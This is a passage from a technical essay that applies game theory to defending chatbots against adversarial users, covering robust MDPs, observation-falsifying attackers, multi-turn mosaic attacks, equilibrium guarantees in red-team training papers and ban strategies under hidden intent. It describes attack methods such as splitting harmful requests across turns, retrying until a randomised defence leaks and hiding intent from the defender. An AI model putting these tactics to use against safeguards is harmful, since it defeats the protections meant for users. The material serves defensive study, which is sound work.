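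This argument depends on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the adversary's choice in one situation does not restrict its choice in another. When this holds for every pair of state and action, researchers call the sets (s, a)-rectangular. An optimal policy can then be deterministic and stationary, a result that *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Iyengar complained that an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the equation without proving that its solution is the best possible guarantee, a step that requires rectangularity.

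The extra computation is modest if one can list the states. On random problems with 500 states, Iyengar solved both the robust and the ordinary equation in about 150 rounds of updating, and the robust one took a little under twice as long. In simulated problems about when to stop a process, robust policies had around 15% less value than ordinary ones under the estimated probabilities, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. The sets in those tests covered only statistical error in the estimates. An attacker who can write any message has far more freedom, so protecting against one may sacrifice much more value.

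The robust formulation is still mathematically a two-player game, because the "min" in the equation is the attacker's move, made after the attacker has read the reply. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) accordingly pairs (s, a)-rectangular robust MDPs with perfect-information stochastic games. The robust formulation gives the developer an algorithm and a clear statement of what the attacker may do, but for a defender who sees the state, it leads to much the same conclusion as the one-to-two theorem.

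### When the best defence must randomise or remember

Other assumptions about the attacker change the answer. One example is a ten-turn conversation in which the defender gives reply A or B at each turn. The attacker determines which replies are harmful, and both players see immediately whether a reply did harm. The state is only the turn number, so a stationary defence doesn't depend on what happened in earlier turns.

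| What the attacker can do | Best defence | Expected number of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Make either reply harmful after seeing which one the defender gave | Any | 10 |
| Make exactly one reply harmful at each turn, before the defender tosses a coin | Toss a fair coin at every turn | 5 |
| Make exactly one reply harmful, and the same one at all ten turns | Toss a fair coin once, then avoid whichever reply is harmful | 1/2 |

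The first row is (s, a)-rectangular. In the second row, making A harmful makes B safe at that turn but doesn't affect other turns. Researchers call this weaker condition s-rectangularity, and *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes it as an adversary choosing independently for each state rather than for each state and action. A defender who always gave the same reply would give ten harmful replies instead of five. This kind of attacker could arise if the defender secretly drew one of two filters before each message arrived, because the attacker would have to write the message without knowing which filter would check it.

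Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied this wider class. If the sets are also convex, meaning that the attacker can choose any mixture of two permitted distributions, a stationary policy is still optimal but may have to randomise. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) reports that they also showed how to compute this policy in polynomial time. The same paper reports a result by Li and Shapiro on when randomisation is unnecessary, stated in terms of saddle points, which are pairs of choices where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The second row has no such pair without randomisation, because the attacker can make whichever reply the defender settles on harmful.

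In the third row, the attacker makes one choice that governs the whole conversation, so neither form of rectangularity holds. The best defence has to randomise and use the conversation history. A defence that ignored the history would still give five harmful replies on average, and the attacker could guarantee a harmful first reply from one that didn't randomise. Wiesemann and his co-authors showed that in general robust MDPs, every optimal policy may have to randomise and use history. Even working out the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known.

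More sophisticated modelling of the uncertainty doesn't help much. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without assumptions about the rewards, the two rectangular kinds of uncertainty set are the only tractable ones. Some other sets have deterministic stationary optima under extra conditions, but these are found by solving a related (s, a)-rectangular problem.

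### Does one attacker with one goal fit?

If the transcript alone determines whether harm occurred and the attacker may write anything at any point, then the attacker's choice of message after one transcript doesn't restrict its choices after others, even if every message serves the same goal. Rectangularity therefore holds. The worst attacker picks the most damaging message each time, and the defender has a deterministic stationary optimum.

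Rectangularity fails if something hidden and fixed at the start affects both the conversation and the payoff, such as the attacker's private target in the model of Guo and colleagues. If harm means obtaining that particular target, a rectangular model overstates the attacker's power, because it lets the attacker pursue one target in the second message and be scored against another in the fifth. Honest users create a similar link between turns, since a user who is honest at the first turn is usually honest at the fourth.

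Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3. But a rectangular model lets the adversary use one proportion of blue balls for the announcement and another for the final colour. If all 60 are green at the announcement, the ball is "not green" with probability 1/3. If all 60 are blue at the reveal, a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. The model's worst-case chance of red is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

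A rectangular model of a hidden goal has the same kind of error. Its guarantees are valid because it includes every real attacker, along with some impossible ones. But the resulting defence may be too cautious, and a defence that inferred the goal from earlier messages might have a stronger guarantee.

Iyengar also compares an adversary who can choose new probabilities on every visit to a state with one who must choose only once. Both do equal damage against a stationary policy. He adds that a stationary policy is not optimal against the adversary who can't change. That claim is too strong for the worst-case guarantee under (s, a)-rectangularity, because this adversary can fix the worst probabilities from the start, and then no policy, even one with memory, gets more than V. Learning over time helps only against milder adversaries. If the state is the transcript, the two adversaries are equivalent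 within one conversation, since no transcript occurs twice.

### When the attacker falsifies what the defender sees

Robust MDPs assume that the decision maker sees the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its state-adversarial MDP, the adversary changes what the agent observes but not the true state, much as a GPS error can make a car appear in the wrong place on its map. A chatbot faces something similar when a user lies about their job, or when an attacker alters a document that an AI agent reads.

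If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary again faces an MDP, whose actions are the false states it can present to the agent. The adversary therefore has a deterministic stationary optimal policy. The agent may not have one, as an example with three states and two actions shows.

| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | Stay, reward 1 | Go to S3, reward 0 |
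| S3 | Stay, reward 1 | Go to S1, reward 0 |

(The list of moves printed in the paper's appendix conflicts with its rewards. The version here reproduces the values it reports.)

The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any state look like any other. An agent that sees the true state takes action 2 in S1 and action 1 elsewhere, which earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing, because the adversary can make it choose the wrong action every time. The guaranteed totals under attack are as follows.

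| Stationary policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Fair coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin works because it ignores the observations, so falsifying them has no effect. No deterministic stationary policy does as well as the coin in all three states, and no stationary policy of any kind is best in all three. To guarantee 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must take action 1 whatever it sees, but then it gets nothing when it actually starts in S1.

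Zhang and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy need not exist, but they count a policy as optimal only if it is the best stationary policy from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls this uniform optimality and distinguishes it from optimality for a given starting state. If the game is known to start in S1, a best stationary policy does exist. It takes action 1 about 90% of the time, regardless of the observed state, and guarantees about 60.7. No stationary policy guarantees more, because the adversary can always show the same state, so that any stationary policy chooses between the two actions with fixed probabilities.

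An agent with one bit of memory does better still. It takes action 2 at the first step and action 1 at every later step, and earns the full 100 without looking at the observations. So although the theorem rules out a memoryless policy that is best from every start, a conversation always begins with an empty transcript and could still have an optimal defence. Memory solves the problem unusually easily here, however, because each action has a predictable result and the agent can work out where it really is. A chatbot can't deduce a user's purpose in this way.

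Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss from false observations is at most a constant times the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in a permitted false one. This bound is lower for an agent that acts similarly in states an attacker can pass off as each other. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is 19,802. The total reward in this example can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities differ by less than about half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues used it mainly as a reason to penalise such differences during training, which made agents more robust in their experiments on video games and simulated control tasks.

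### Why defending can be harder than attacking

Fixing the adversary leaves the agent with a partially observable MDP (POMDP) rather than an MDP. The agent sees only signs of the true state, and its best action can depend on everything it has observed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses both one-player problems in training. It learns an adversary against a frozen agent, improves the agent against the frozen adversary, and repeats.

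McMahan and colleagues found the same imbalance for their wider range of attacks. They model defence as a turn-based game in which the defender sees only part of the state. If the attacker's only goal is to harm the defender, any equilibrium of this game contains an optimal defence. In general, both that defence and the best attack on it depend on history.

Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, including when both players must ignore history. The proof allows the attacker exactly one falsification in each state, so the attacker has no decisions to make and the defender faces an ordinary POMDP, which is already hard. The problem is therefore hard even against a completely predictable attacker, because the defender can't fully observe the state.

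When the defender sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify it, the problem becomes a game of perfect information. McMahan and colleagues show that if the attacker is purely hostile, the defender then has an optimal stationary defence, computable in time polynomial in the size of the game, provided that there are finitely many possible rewards. In a game of fixed length, the defender finds an optimal defence by working backwards from the last step and doesn't need to randomise.

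McMahan and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent has 20 steps to reach the far corner without entering lava. The best ordinary route scores 3. An attacker who could interfere in two areas near the edges reduced the score to −100 by falsifying observations, to 0 by moving the agent, and to −160 by changing its actions. The optimal defence still scored 3 under the strongest attack, because it took an equally quick route between the two areas, where the attacker couldn't interfere. They warn that an optimal defence may be useless against an attacker with too much power, and urge defenders to improve detection so that fewer attacks are possible. A chatbot has no equivalent of the safe route, since the attacker writes every message it has to answer.

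## Proofs for conversations in which the defender sees everything

The defender in McMahan and colleagues' grid could plan well once it saw the true state. A chatbot is in the same position if the transcript alone determines what the user can do next and whether the conversation counts as harmful.

### Solving the conversation from its last turn

Suppose the vocabulary is finite, messages and replies have a maximum length, and the conversation ends after a fixed number of turns. Then there are finitely many transcripts, and they form a tree in which each message or reply leads to a longer transcript. *Backward induction* solves the game by working back from the ends of the branches.

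1. Score every finished transcript.
2. For each transcript that awaits the defender's last reply, pick the reply that leads to the highest score, and give the transcript that score.
3. For each transcript that awaits the attacker's message, take the lowest score among the transcripts the attacker can produce from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, one turn earlier each time, until the empty transcript has a score. This score is the value of the game.

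The replies from step 2 make up the defence. It is deterministic because it has one reply for each transcript, and stationary because the transcript is the state. As with rectangular robust MDPs, randomising would not help, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

Etessami's *Games of Perfect Information* presents Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that every finite game of perfect information, with any number of players, has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy if the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is also *subgame-perfect*, which means that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every position in the game, including positions that players who follow them never reach. So under these assumptions an optimal fixed defence exists, and the proof doesn't need the one-to-two theorem.

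### The size of the tree

If a model has a vocabulary of V tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) and a transcript can be at most L tokens long, there are V + V² + … + V^L possible transcripts, or roughly V^L. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's states this way, where each state is a string of tokens that fits in the context window, the longest text the model can read at once. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the paper estimates about 10^9632 pairs of a state and a next token, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens has about 10^5,000,000 states.

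Most of these strings are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the rules of natural language reduce the count to about V × b^(L−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. If b were 10, GPT-3 would still have about 10^2052 states. A defender who wants a worst-case guarantee can't rely on even this reduction, because attackers don't have to write natural language. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn that automated attackers trained only to succeed may resort to odd strings or ciphertext.

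There are too many transcripts to find the optimal rule by enumeration, but a defender can still have a rule. A neural network already assigns reply probabilities to every transcript that fits in its window, using far fewer parameters than there are transcripts. However, nobody can work through the tree to compare the network's rule with the optimal one.

### A game with two turns

A game small enough to solve by hand shows what an optimal defence looks like. It models a mosaic attack, in which requests that are harmless on their own become harmful in combination. In each of two turns, the attacker sends request A or request C, and the defender, which sees the whole transcript, answers or refuses. The defender scores 1 for each answer and 0 for each refusal, but it loses 10 if it has answered both A and C, which leaves it with 1 + 1 − 10 = −8.

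The proof starts with the last reply. The table covers games that open with A, and games that open with C are the same with the letters swapped.

| Reply to A in the first turn | Second request | Total if the defender now answers | Total if it now refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | C | −8 | 1 |
| Answered | A | 2 | 1 |
| Refused | C | 1 | 0 |
| Refused | A | 1 | 0 |

The defender should therefore refuse C if it has answered A, and answer in the other three cases. One step earlier, the attacker picks the second request. If the defender answered A, the attacker should send C, which limits the total to 1. If the defender refused A, the total is 1 whichever request comes next.

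Both first replies thus guarantee 1, so the optimal defence isn't unique. Answering is the more sensible choice because it earns 2 from a user who just repeats the first request. This defence answers the first request and then refuses only a request that would complete the pair.

No defence can guarantee more than 1. If the attacker sends A and then C regardless of the replies, the defender gets −8 for answering both, 1 for answering only one and 0 for answering neither. The value of the game is therefore exactly 1.

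The defender has ten decision points, two in the first turn and eight in the second. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic rules, but backward induction finds an optimal one with ten comparisons.

### When the one-to-two theorem adds something

The theorem of Gimbert and Zielonka is true but redundant for a conversation with a turn limit and the transcript as its state. The obvious way to check its one-player hypothesis is backward induction, which works just as easily for two players. The theorem becomes useful when the conversation has no last turn and the state is smaller than the transcript.

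In the game above, the defender needs to know only which requests it has already answered and which one it now faces. That makes eight possible situations, however long the conversation lasts. A ten-turn version of the game has 699,050 possible transcripts in which the defender must reply next.

We can run backward induction on the eight situations as well, but the optimal rule may then depend on how many turns remain. Take a 20-turn version in which the defender loses the 10 only once, when it completes the pair. An attacker who has obtained an answer to A will ask for C at every later turn. A defender that always refuses C ends with 1, while one that answers everything ends with 20 − 10 = 10. Completing the pair is therefore optimal with 19 turns left, but a mistake with five left.

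If the conversation never ends and has a discount factor of 0.8 per turn, backward induction has no last turn to start from. But discounted payoffs satisfy the one-to-two theorem, so some deterministic rule over the eight situations is optimal. Completing the pair yields 1 − 10 = −9 immediately and 4 from later answers, for a total of −5, while refusing C forever yields 0. The optimal defence therefore again answers everything except a request that would complete the pair. This rule doesn't depend on the turn number, and it guarantees a payoff of 1.

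With a discount factor above 0.9, the later answers outweigh the loss, and the optimal defence completes the pair. If the payoff is the long-run average, a single loss of 10 does not change it. So a proof that an optimal defence exists does not guarantee protection against a harmful combination unless the score penalises that combination heavily enough.

Real chatbots come close to this endless game when a conversation outgrows the context window. In the model of Zekri and colleagues, each new token then pushes out the oldest one, so play can continue for ever over a finite set of states. The one-to-two theorem covers this game for qualifying payoffs, provided the text in the window determines each reward. If the answer to A has dropped out, that text no longer determines whether answering C is harmless or carries a penalty of 10.

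### Guarantees for a single exchange

Some of the best-known proofs about language models concern a simpler game with one prompt and one reply. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which introduces the Self-RedTeam training method, an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to any prompt.

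The proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything. It is complete if the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually draw their replies at random. For such a defender, the comparison shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0, so good replies can offset unsafe ones.

This can happen at an equilibrium. Suppose there are only two prompts. P is a harmful request for which no reply is better than a refusal, and Q is an ordinary question with a good, safe answer.

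| Prompt | Best safe reply | Refusal | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends P and the defender always refuses it. The attacker never sends Q, but if it did, the defender would give the good answer 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, for an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker wants a low score, so it has no reason to switch from P, where the defender gets 0. The defender can't improve its result either, because 0 is the best possible score on P. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer Q unsafely 40% of the time.

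The leak is possible only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. On any prompt it does send, the defender would raise its score by replacing unsafe replies with refusals, so it can't be giving any. On the other prompts, the average must merely be no lower than the value v of the game. If safe replies to a prompt score m on average and a share q of all replies is unsafe, this means that

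(1 − q)m − q ≥ v, or q ≤ (m − v)/(1 + m).

With m = 1 and v = 0, up to half the replies can be unsafe. If safe replies never score above 0, as in La Malfa and colleagues' safety game, that limit falls to zero. The room for unsafe replies therefore comes from combining helpfulness and safety in one score.

The leaky defence is even minimax-optimal, because no defence can guarantee more than 0 against P. But an attacker who wants one unsafe reply and doesn't care about the average score would keep sending Q until they got one.

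*MAGIC* closes this gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Its Theorem 3.2 states that if every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, then every reply the defender gives with positive probability in such an equilibrium also scores at least 0.

For any given prompt, M is the highest score a reply can get. The proof requires that some reply gets this score, which is certain if there are finitely many replies. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored less than M, its average would be below M, and it could do better by always giving a best reply. So every reply it uses scores M, which is at least the fallback's score. In the example, the defender would have to give the good answer to Q every time.

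The earlier Self-RedTeam theorem is weaker than the one in *MAGIC* because it uses a Nash equilibrium, which lets the defender reply badly to prompts the attacker doesn't send. The subgame-perfect equilibrium in *MAGIC* rules out such replies. *MAGIC* attributes the weakness to simultaneous moves, but the Self-RedTeam defender also reads the prompt before replying.

The proof of Theorem 3.2 does not use the attacker's reward. A defender that sees everything and replies last faces a separate one-player problem for each prompt. If it solves all of them, it is safe however the attacker chooses its prompts. The theorem leaves the developer with two harder tasks, finding the best reply to every possible prompt and making sure that the score reflects harm. Both papers define a safe reply by its score, so a harmful reply that the judge scores at 0 or above counts as safe.

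Ordinary sampling also conflicts with the theorem. The models that Zekri and colleagues describe choose each token through a *softmax*, a function that gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. Such a model can produce any reply of permitted length, including unsafe ones, so it can't be a subgame-perfect defender if some replies are worse than others. The developer would have to make the model choose a best reply deterministically or block every inferior one. Making unsafe replies very rare may be good enough in practice, but an attacker who can retry thousands of times will eventually see one.

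Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. *MAGIC* says that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and its algorithm instead improves the attacker and the defender in turn. Self-RedTeam trains on extra rewards that its theorem leaves out, such as a reward for following a set format. Its appendix treats these rewards as limits on the permitted strategies, under which the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts and the defender must not refuse them. It then states that the guarantee still applies "verbatim".

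The proof does not work as it stands under the new limits, because it relies on an attacker that sends one bad prompt every time and a defender that refuses everything, and the limits exclude both. One could repair it with an attacker that changes only its harmful prompts and a defender that refuses only those, but this defender would have to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

### From one exchange to a whole conversation

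Applying a single-exchange theorem at every turn doesn't protect the whole conversation. In the two-turn game, answering A alone is safe, and so is answering C alone. A defender whose score covers only the current exchange can satisfy Theorem 3.2 at both turns and still finish with −8.

Scoring the whole conversation avoids this error but weakens the theorem. In the 20-turn game, the subgame-perfect defender gives the reply that completes the pair, because later answers make up for the loss. The theorem guarantees only that, from any transcript onwards, a subgame-perfect defender will score at least as much on average as it would by refusing everything from then on. The score rules out every harmful reply only if later rewards cannot compensate for harm.

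Ma and colleagues proposed an early model of the whole conversation. The attacker and the defender alternate sentences for a fixed number of rounds, each can base its next sentence on the dialogue so far, and the defender's total is the sum of its scores in each round. They judged that solving the tree of possible dialogues directly would take too much computation, since it would mean searching the entire vocabulary at every step. Their algorithm uses a table of complete models instead.

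1. Start with one attacking model and one defending model.
2. Let every attacker play every defender, and record the average results in a table.
3. Solve the table as a game in which each side picks a model without seeing the other's choice. The solution is a set of probabilities for each side.
4. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, add both to the table, and repeat.

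They prove that the mixtures converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The proof requires the new models in step 4 to be close to the best possible responses, but in practice they come from a reinforcement learning algorithm, which may not find such responses. The resulting defence is a random draw from several models, even though the full tree has a deterministic optimum. Randomness helps because in the table, as in the earlier game with defences T and B, both sides choose at the same time.

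*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* models the conversation as a game tree. The state is the conversation history, which both players see, and the equilibrium is found by backward induction over a fixed number of rounds. The defender's payoff is −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for any other ending. Later answers can't compensate for a jailbreak, so an optimal defender never allows one, as long as it can always block. But blocking everybody is also optimal, as in La Malfa and colleagues' safety game.

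The paper uses an example to argue that the defender should look ahead. The defender receives a suspicious role-play request and can accept it, reject it or redirect the user to something safer. Redirecting avoids immediate harm but keeps the conversation going, and the attacker's follow-up then succeeds. This is a danger for a defender that makes mistakes. An optimal defender can still reject the follow-up, so redirecting is as safe as rejecting.

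Since the full tree is far too large to solve, the paper uses a local condition instead. The current conversation must not contain a jailbreak, and small variations on the attacker's prompt must succeed at an average rate of at most ε. An adaptive attacker can do better than the average, though. If ε is 5% and the attacker tries 20 random variations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

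The defence built on this condition, called the Purple Agent, simulates possible attacks and blocks prompts that closely resemble successful ones. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers averaged 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. The optimal defence in the paper's game would have allowed no jailbreaks.

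## Proofs for a defender who cannot see intent

If each transcript has the same score whoever wrote it, a defender that can work through the whole tree of transcripts doesn't need to know why the user is writing, because its guarantee holds for every purpose a user could have. Hidden intent matters when the right reply to the same words depends on who is asking. For example, a locked-out homeowner and a burglar can both ask how to open a lock without its key. A defender that tries to help the homeowner and refuse the burglar isn't playing a game of perfect information, so Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem doesn't apply.

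### One request from two kinds of user

Suppose that refusing a benign user costs the defender 1 and answering a malicious one costs 3.

| | Benign user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 3 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Answering a malicious user incurs a loss of 3, and refusing a benign user incurs a loss of 1. The best deterministic defence is therefore to always refuse, which has a worst-case loss of 1. A defender that refuses with probability q has an expected loss of q with a benign user and 3(1 − q) with a malicious one. Both equal 0.75 when q is 3/4. No defence has a lower worst-case expected loss, because if a quarter of users are malicious, the average loss is 3 × 1/4 from answering and 1 × 3/4 from refusing, so every defence averages 0.75.

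Both one-player problems in this game have deterministic solutions. If the share of malicious users is fixed and known, the defender should refuse when it is above 1/4 and answer when it is below. If the defence is fixed, the worst user is whichever kind causes the greater loss. But when neither is fixed, the optimal defence has to randomise, so the one-player result does not extend to two players.

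A developer who knows the share of malicious users doesn't need the coin. If that share is 1%, answering everybody loses only 0.03 per request. The coin protects a developer who doesn't know the share, or who expects it to rise once attackers learn that the chatbot answers everybody.

The defender also has to remember the result of the toss. If it tosses again for every message, a malicious user who asks ten times gets at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If it tosses once per user and keeps the result, the probability stays at 25% unless the user opens a new account.

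### Ending a conversation for good

Some decisions, such as closing an account, can't be reversed. Gillette's Big Match of 1957, the prediction game from the first section, is a simple model of such a decision. In each turn, the user either attacks or behaves, and at the same moment the defender either continues or bans the user. The entries are the defender's payoffs.

| | User attacks | User behaves |
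|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1 |
| Ban | 1 in this and every later turn | 0 in this and every later turn |

The defender wants a high long-run average, but a user who tosses a fair coin every turn keeps it to at most 1/2. Every stationary defence guarantees an average of only 0, as explained in the first section.

Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, adds that the defender can't guarantee a positive amount by varying the ban probability with the turn number either. If these probabilities make an eventual ban certain, the user behaves until the ban comes, and the defender ends up with 0. Otherwise, there is some turn after which a ban is very unlikely. The user behaves until that turn and attacks from then on, which leaves the defender with almost nothing.

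In Renault's version of Blackwell and Ferguson's solution, the defender chooses a whole number M and bans the user on each turn with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where m is the number of turns in which the user has behaved minus the number in which it has attacked. If M is 9, the ban probability starts at 1%. It rises to 4% when the user has attacked five more times than it has behaved, and to 100% when the difference is nine. It falls each time the user behaves.

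With M = 9, the long-run guarantee, M/(2(M + 1)), is 0.45. The proof shows that one more turn leaves the guarantee unchanged, whatever the user does.

- If the user attacks, there is a 1% chance of a correct ban, worth 1. Otherwise, the defender continues as if M were 8, with a guarantee of 4/9. The total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 4/9 = 0.45.
- If the user behaves, there is a 1% chance of a wrong ban, worth 0. Otherwise, the defender continues as if M were 10, with a guarantee of 5/11. The total is 0.99 × 5/11 = 0.45.

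The result holds even counting the turns before a ban, because attacks can never get more than nine ahead. Over 100 turns, the defender still averages at least 0.405. A larger M brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer to have an effect.

The value of the game is therefore 1/2, but the defender has no optimal strategy. *Simplifying optimal strategies in stochastic games* (1998) proves that, for average payoffs, a player who has an optimal strategy also has stationary strategies arbitrarily close to optimal, and it shows how to construct them.

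By contrast, Neyman (2026) notes in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* that every stationary strategy in the Big Match falls short of the value by at least 1/2. The defender can therefore keep improving its guarantee but never reach the best one.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value in this sense, even when the players move simultaneously, as long as both see the state and all past actions. For any margin of error, each player has a single strategy that guarantees a result within that margin of the value, or better, in every sufficiently long game, without knowing how long the game will last. The player acts as if later rewards were discounted and keeps adjusting the discount, becoming more patient after good results and less patient after bad ones.

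These guarantees depend on how one averages payoffs over time. Neyman constructs an unusual average of infinite payoff sequences that doesn't change when the sequence shifts by one turn. Under this average, the defender in the Big Match can't guarantee an average payoff above 0, and the user can't hold that payoff below 1/2, so the game has no value. Perfect-information games don't have this problem, because stationary strategies that are optimal for the ordinary long-run average remain optimal for every average of this kind.

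The Big Match is also much easier when the defender knows how many turns remain. With n turns left, banning with probability 1/(n + 1) guarantees an average of 1/2, so the defender bans with probability 1/11 when ten turns remain and 1/2 in the last turn. If each turn counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, a fixed ban probability of about 1% is optimal. The game is harder when the user may stay indefinitely, because even a clock and any finite amount of memory that the user can observe are not enough, according to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025).

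One important weakness of the analogy with a chatbot is that a chatbot reads the message before it decides. If every message plainly showed whether the user was attacking, a deterministic, stationary defence could get 1 in every turn by banning attackers and continuing with everyone else. However, the defender in the Big Match has the advantage of learning after each turn whether the user attacked, whereas a chatbot may never find out what the homeowner or burglar did with its answer.

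### What a message reveals

Real messages usually carry some evidence about intent, but attackers can choose how much. Suppose 10% of the people asking about locks are malicious, and each request is either vague or detailed. Benign users send detailed requests 20% of the time. The defender still loses 1 for refusing a benign user. It loses 3 for answering a malicious user's detailed request and 1 for answering a vague one, because a vague request gets a less useful answer.

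The defender should answer all vague requests, since most come from benign users. The table shows the defender's options for detailed requests, with the average loss per user when malicious users respond to each option as harmfully as they can.

| Reply to detailed requests | Cost from benign users | Cost from malicious users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Always answer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
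| Answer one in three at random | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The random rule is optimal, even though the defender reads the message first and knows the share of malicious users. Under this rule, a detailed request is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 to an attacker, the same as a vague one. If malicious users send detailed requests 60% of the time, every defence has a loss of at least 0.22.

The defender's belief state is its probability distribution over what it can't see, which here is just the probability that the user is malicious. Bayes' rule updates this probability after each message, but the calculation requires knowing how often malicious users send such messages. If benign users send detailed requests 20% of the time and malicious users send them 90% of the time, a detailed request raises the probability from 10% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. If malicious users also send them 20% of the time, the probability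 stays at 10%.

A defender that learns these frequencies from old conversations can therefore misjudge requests as soon as malicious users react. Suppose it sees the 90% figure and starts refusing all detailed requests. Malicious users switch to vague ones, so only benign users still send detailed requests. Once the defender learns this, it starts answering detailed requests again, and malicious users go back to sending them.

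Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied the repeated version of this problem in the 1960s. In their model, one player knows which of several games is being played, while the other knows only the probability of each. The players repeat the same game and see each other's moves, so whenever the informed player uses its knowledge, it may reveal some of it.

For example, suppose an attacker wants either document A or document B, with equal probability. In each turn, it requests one document, and the defender locks one before seeing the request. The attacker scores a point if it requests the document it wants and finds it unlocked. If there is only one turn, the attacker should request the document it wants, which succeeds half the time against a defender that locks one at random. If it does this every turn, the defender learns which document to lock, and the attacker's long-run average falls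 to 0. If the attacker instead ignores which document it wants and requests one at random each turn, it scores in a quarter of the turns on average, however many turns there are.

Aumann and Maschler proved that no plan does better in the long run. Let u(p) be the attacker's value when the defender's belief is p and the attacker doesn't use its private knowledge. In the document game, p is the probability that the attacker wants A, and u(p) = p(1 − p). An attacker can send signals that split p into several beliefs whose weighted average is still p. The value of the long game is the highest average of u that such a split can achieve. This equals the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Since p(1 − p) is concave, splitting doesn't help and the attacker should reveal nothing. In other games, revealing part or all of the information is better.

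In the lock example, malicious users partly reveal their intent. When they send detailed requests 60% of the time, a detailed request raises the defender's belief that the user is malicious from 10% to 25%, and a vague one lowers it to about 5%. Aumann and Maschler's informed player is hostile whichever game is being played, whereas real benign users have no reason to confuse the defender. Attackers can still imitate benign users' usual behaviour, however.

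### When the belief serves as the state

A POMDP is a one-player decision problem with a hidden state. The player's belief about that state contains everything from the past that matters for future decisions, so we can treat it as the state of an ordinary MDP, although there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, extend this idea to a game in which the state is hidden only from the defender. The attacker sees the state and the full history, and is uncertain only about the defender's current action. The defender sees its own actions and some observations, but not its rewards.

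They justify this as a worst-case assumption, since a defender often can't tell how much an intruder knows. In a zero-sum game, a guarantee against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one. The assumption also simplifies the analysis, because a fully informed attacker can work out the defender's belief. If both players lacked information, each might have to consider the other's beliefs, the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on. Horák and Bosanský's *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* avoids this regress in another class of games, in which both players lack information but each can reconstruct the other's beliefs.

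With discounted rewards, the value V of a belief b satisfies

V(b) = max over x of min over y of { expected reward + γ Σ P(a, o) V(b′) }

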